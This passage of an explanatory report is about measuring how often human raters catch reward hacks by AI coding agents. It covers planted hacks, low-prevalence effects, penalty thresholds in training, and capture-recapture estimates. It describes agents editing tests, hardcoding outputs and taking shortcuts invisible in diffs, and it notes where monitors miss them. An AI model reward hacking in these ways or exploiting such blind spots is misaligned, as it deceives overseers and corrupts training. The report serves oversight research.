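- precision is 8 / (8 + 49) = 14%

Six out of seven flags are therefore wrong, although the raters flag very few sound changes. A false alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic, since people judging AI-written code in the earlier experiments had rates of 26% and about 34%. Precision changes greatly with prevalence, even if the raters perform exactly the same:

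| Prevalence | Hacks in 1,000 changes | Caught | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 25 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

At 2% prevalence, the 943 changes that raters pass still contain 12 hacks, so review only lowers the share of hacks from 2% of all changes to 1.3% of accepted ones.

The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how often its agents hack. If someone checks all 57 flags and confirms 8 hacks, a catch rate of 40% implies 8 / 0.4 = 20 hacks in total. If the true catch rate is only 20%, there were 40.

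### Do people miss more hacks when hacks are rare?

Research on visual search suggests that the catch rate will fall as prevalence falls, although the calculation so far has held it constant. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people looking for a target in a series of images miss it more often when few images contain one. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

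The effect also appears in professionals doing their ordinary jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, raising the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

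| | Ordinary work, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The setting differed as well as the prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap.

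One type of target can also be rarer than the rest. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Raters who see a hardcoded output every week but a skipped test once a year could therefore be good at catching hardcoded outputs and poor at catching skipped tests.

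*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful explanation. People respond faster when targets are rare, and many of their misses are hasty responses that they correct if they get the chance. Haste should matter less for a rater who spends 20 minutes on a change than for someone pressing a button every few seconds. However, the radiologists weren't doing a rapid laboratory task either, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

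In one security experiment, people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. No published experiment appears to have varied the prevalence of defects or hacks in code review. Dissanayake and colleagues observed short-lived alertness after a visible failure, which is consistent with an effect of prevalence, but their evidence for it comes from very few people.

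Nearly all the experiments behind the starting range used code in which defects were common, so it is sensible to reduce the estimate somewhat for rarity. The radiologists' results suggest two ways to calculate the reduction. They caught 88% of cancers in the laboratory and 70% in ordinary work, so their ordinary rate was 80% of their laboratory rate. Reducing the company's estimate by the same proportion would lower it from 38% to 30%. The other way is to use the odds of catching a cancer, which fell from 88:12 to 70:30, or by about two-thirds. The same reduction in odds would lower 38% to 16%. Neither calculation is very reliable, because mammograms are so different from code, but the company should plan for about 30% and be prepared for less. At 30%, its raters would catch 6 of the 20 hacks each month.

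### When hacking becomes unprofitable in training

A catch rate of 30% may be enough to deter hacking if raters' verdicts help to train the agent. Let

- q = the chance that an honest attempt succeeds
- R = the reward for a successful change
- P = the penalty for a hack that raters catch
- r = the raters' catch rate

Assume that failed honest attempts earn nothing, hacks always pass the tests, and raters never flag honest work. The average reward is then qR for honest work and (1 − r)R − rP for hacking. Honest work pays better if

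qR > R − r(R + P)

which rearranges to

r > (1 − q)R / (R + P)

The required catch rates are:

| Honest success rate | No penalty | Penalty equal to the reward | Penalty three times the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 23% |

Hard tasks require a much higher catch rate, because an agent that would probably fail with an honest attempt gives up less by hacking. A larger penalty can compensate for a low catch rate, but it also does more harm when raters flag honest work by mistake. If raters wrongly flag a share f of successful honest changes, and those changes get the same penalty as hacks, the required catch rate rises by q × f.

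In the formula, r is the catch rate for all hacks in training, including those in changes that nobody reads. If raters with a catch rate of 30% read a tenth of the changes, r is 3%. With an honest success rate of 50%, the penalty would then have to be about 16 times the reward. The company should also calculate r separately for each kind of hack, since training could shift the agent towards the kind that raters catch least often.

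Passing this threshold doesn't guarantee that training will remove the behaviour. The formula compares average rewards, and an agent that never succeeds honestly on a task gets no examples of honest success to learn from.

### Planting hacks in raters' ordinary work

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine quality checks. It is also a good model for measuring raters. A rating programme could work as follows.

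1. **Start from real changes.** Take changes that agents made honestly and add a hack to some of them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, did this with records of agents' research work. An AI model inserted commands that carried out a chosen type of hack, and then changed only the later outputs that the hack would have affected. For a code change, this means rerunning the tests and editing the agent's summary if it would give the plant away.

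2. **Have someone else check each plant.** The checker should confirm that it is a hack under the programme's written rules and that a rater could find it in the material provided. Li and colleagues used two AI models as checkers, and people settled the cases on which the models disagreed.

3. **Add the plants slowly.** Adding 50 at once to a month's 1,000 changes would raise prevalence from 2% to 6.7%. Adding 10 a month for five months would raise it only to 3%. Each plant should go to one rater, through the same queue as everything else.

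4. **Count a catch only if the rater names the hack.** The rater needn't use the right category, though. In the human audit by Jiang and colleagues, the annotator matched the exact category in only 78.5% of cases, mostly because similar categories, such as hardcoding and special-casing, were hard to separate.

5. **Remove each plant after the verdict.** It must not reach the product or the agent's training data. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was a plant only if they tried to file a final abnormal report.

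Raters should know that some changes contain planted hacks, but not which ones. The radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, and none reported recognising a planted case.

The programme also has to count false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* compared eight AI models as reviewers in tests with planted defects. The three that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the largest number of sound changes. For human raters, the ordinary queue provides most of the data needed. If someone checks every flag on the 1,000 real changes and finds that 49 were wrong, the false alarm rate is 49 divided by the number of sound changes. When hacks are rare, nearly all 1,000 changes are sound, so a few missed hacks barely affect the rate.

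### How many plants are enough

Suppose raters catch 20 of 50 planted hacks. The measured catch rate is 40%, but another 50 plants of the same kind would probably give a different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the figure. A method that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval. With n plants and a share p caught, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

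where z = 1.96. For a measured catch rate of 40%, this gives:

| Plants | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17 to 69% |
| 20 | 8 | 22 to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 28 to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31 to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33 to 47% |

Ten planted hacks give very little information about the catch rate. Fifty give an interval about as narrow as the range from the worked estimate, and they test the company's own raters on its own code, so the measured rate should then replace the estimate. Halving the width of the interval takes about 200. To compare the catch rates for test edits and hardcoded outputs, the company needs about 50 of each.

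*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports intervals for a small test in which an AI auditor examined 12 pairs of programs, each with one sound version and one with a planted defect. The auditor caught 10 of the 12 defects, with an interval of 55 to 95% for the catch rate. It accepted all 12 sound versions, but the interval for that result is 76 to 100%, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 24%.

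The formula assumes that the results are independent. Showing five planted hacks to ten raters also produces 50 verdicts, but if one hack is unusually hard to spot, all ten raters will probably miss it. Fifty different hacks, each reviewed once, give a much better estimate of the programme's overall catch rate, but they are not enough to rank individual raters, who would see only a few each.

### When plants differ from real hacks

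The measured catch rate will be too high if planted hacks are easier to catch than real ones. Programmes have to rely on planted hacks partly because natural ones can be scarce. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the hacks they did see covered only a few types. Their benchmark contains 41 records with natural hacks and 128 with planted ones.

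Checking that planted hacks are realistic helps, but it can also remove the hacks that are hardest to recognise. The engineers who vetted hacks for Deshpande and colleagues rejected more examples in subjective categories, such as code that manipulates how it runs.

The company can check whether its planted test edits are as hard to catch as real ones. A script can list every change to an existing test, and the company keeps that list from the raters. After the raters finish, an expert decides which of the edits were hacks, and the company counts how many of those the raters caught. If raters catch 60% of the planted test edits but only 30% of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy. With at most 20 real hacks a month, this comparison will take several months. Hardcoded outputs are harder to check because no script finds all of them.

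### When raters learn the plants

Raters may learn to recognise planted hacks by their style, especially if one person writes them all or the company reuses them. The miss rate could then fall even if raters are no better at catching real hacks. The company should write new hacks for each round, vary who writes them, and avoid clues such as unusual file names or dates.

Planted hacks can also change what raters look for. Airport security has long used a similar method, called Threat Image Projection, to train screeners and monitor their performance. The system, which many countries require, adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one.

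Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this approach also helps people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with known targets and feedback helped the students find a larger share of the other targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared among the added images. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

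Planted hacks may help raters catch real hacks that resemble them, so a catch rate measured with planted hacks can overstate how well raters do without them. The simplest remedy is to keep planting hacks at the same low rate after the test ends. If all the planted hacks are hardcoded outputs, though, raters may get no better at noticing edits to the tests.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A company has good reason to use planted hacks for measurement, but it shouldn't count on them to improve its raters.

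### Hacks that no rater can see

Planted hacks test only whether raters catch hacks that they could find in the diff. The diff may look sound when an agent copies a published fix, or when it uses a shortcut that shows only in the record of its steps, as in the *BAITBENCH* task described earlier. If raters catch 40% of visible hacks and half of all hacks are invisible in the diff, they catch only 20% overall, but a test with visible plants would still put the rate at about 40%, however many plants it used.

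Giving raters the full record would make more hacks visible, but few people could read it all. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the typical record contained more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The best AI monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the hacking commands in each record, and an average of 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack. A company can plant hacks in these records too, but it should report the result separately from the raters' catch rate on diffs.

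### Estimating missed hacks from two raters

Capture-recapture, the correction for pooled finds mentioned earlier, can estimate the number of missed hacks without planting any. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later catch another group. If many of the second group have tags, the population is probably small. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

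Suppose two raters independently read the same set of changes. Rater A finds 12 hacks, rater B finds 10, and 6 are in both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests that B catches about half of all hacks. If B's 10 are half of the total, there are about 20:

total = A's finds × B's finds / finds in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them, the raters found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hacks, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. The estimated catch rate is 12 / 20 = 60% for A and 10 / 20 = 50% for B. The total is uncertain because there are so few hacks. A standard adjustment for small samples gives a total of 19.4, with an approximate 95% interval of 16 to 25.

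The company has to record which hacks each rater found, not just how many. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it can then add up the counts from all the changes. The three totals it needs here are the 6 hacks that only A found, the 4 that only B found, and the 6 that both found. Someone should check the flags first, because a false alarm on one list raises the estimate. If two of A's 12 flags were wrong, the estimate would fall to 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17.

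The method usually underestimates the total, because raters tend to miss the same hard hacks. In the earlier example, each rater had a 70% chance of catching each hack in the easy half and a 10% chance in the hard half. Out of 100 hacks, each rater would find 40 on average, with 25 in common (24.5 easy and 0.5 hard). The estimated total is therefore 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, so each rater appears to catch 62.5% of the hacks when the true rate is 40%.

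Studies of software inspections found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute it to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience from past inspections. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the underestimate was largest with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, it recommends a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k raters,

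total = different hacks found + hacks found by only one rater × (k − 1) / k

If four raters find 16 different hacks and 6 of those appear on only one rater's list, the estimated total is 16 + 6 × 3/4 = 20.5. Having four people read every change would be expensive, but a company could do it for a small sample of changes.

If prevalence is 2%, two raters would each need to read about 1,000 changes to encounter the 20 hacks in the example. Planting hacks takes much less work. Capture-recapture is more useful as a check on sets where hacks are common, such as changes that a script has flagged, and it has the advantage of using real hacks. It should give a higher catch rate than the plants do. In the example with easy and hard hacks, realistic plants would correctly show 40% while capture-recapture showed 62.5%, so a lower rate from the plants doesn't prove that they are too hard. If the plants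 give the higher rate, they are probably too easy.
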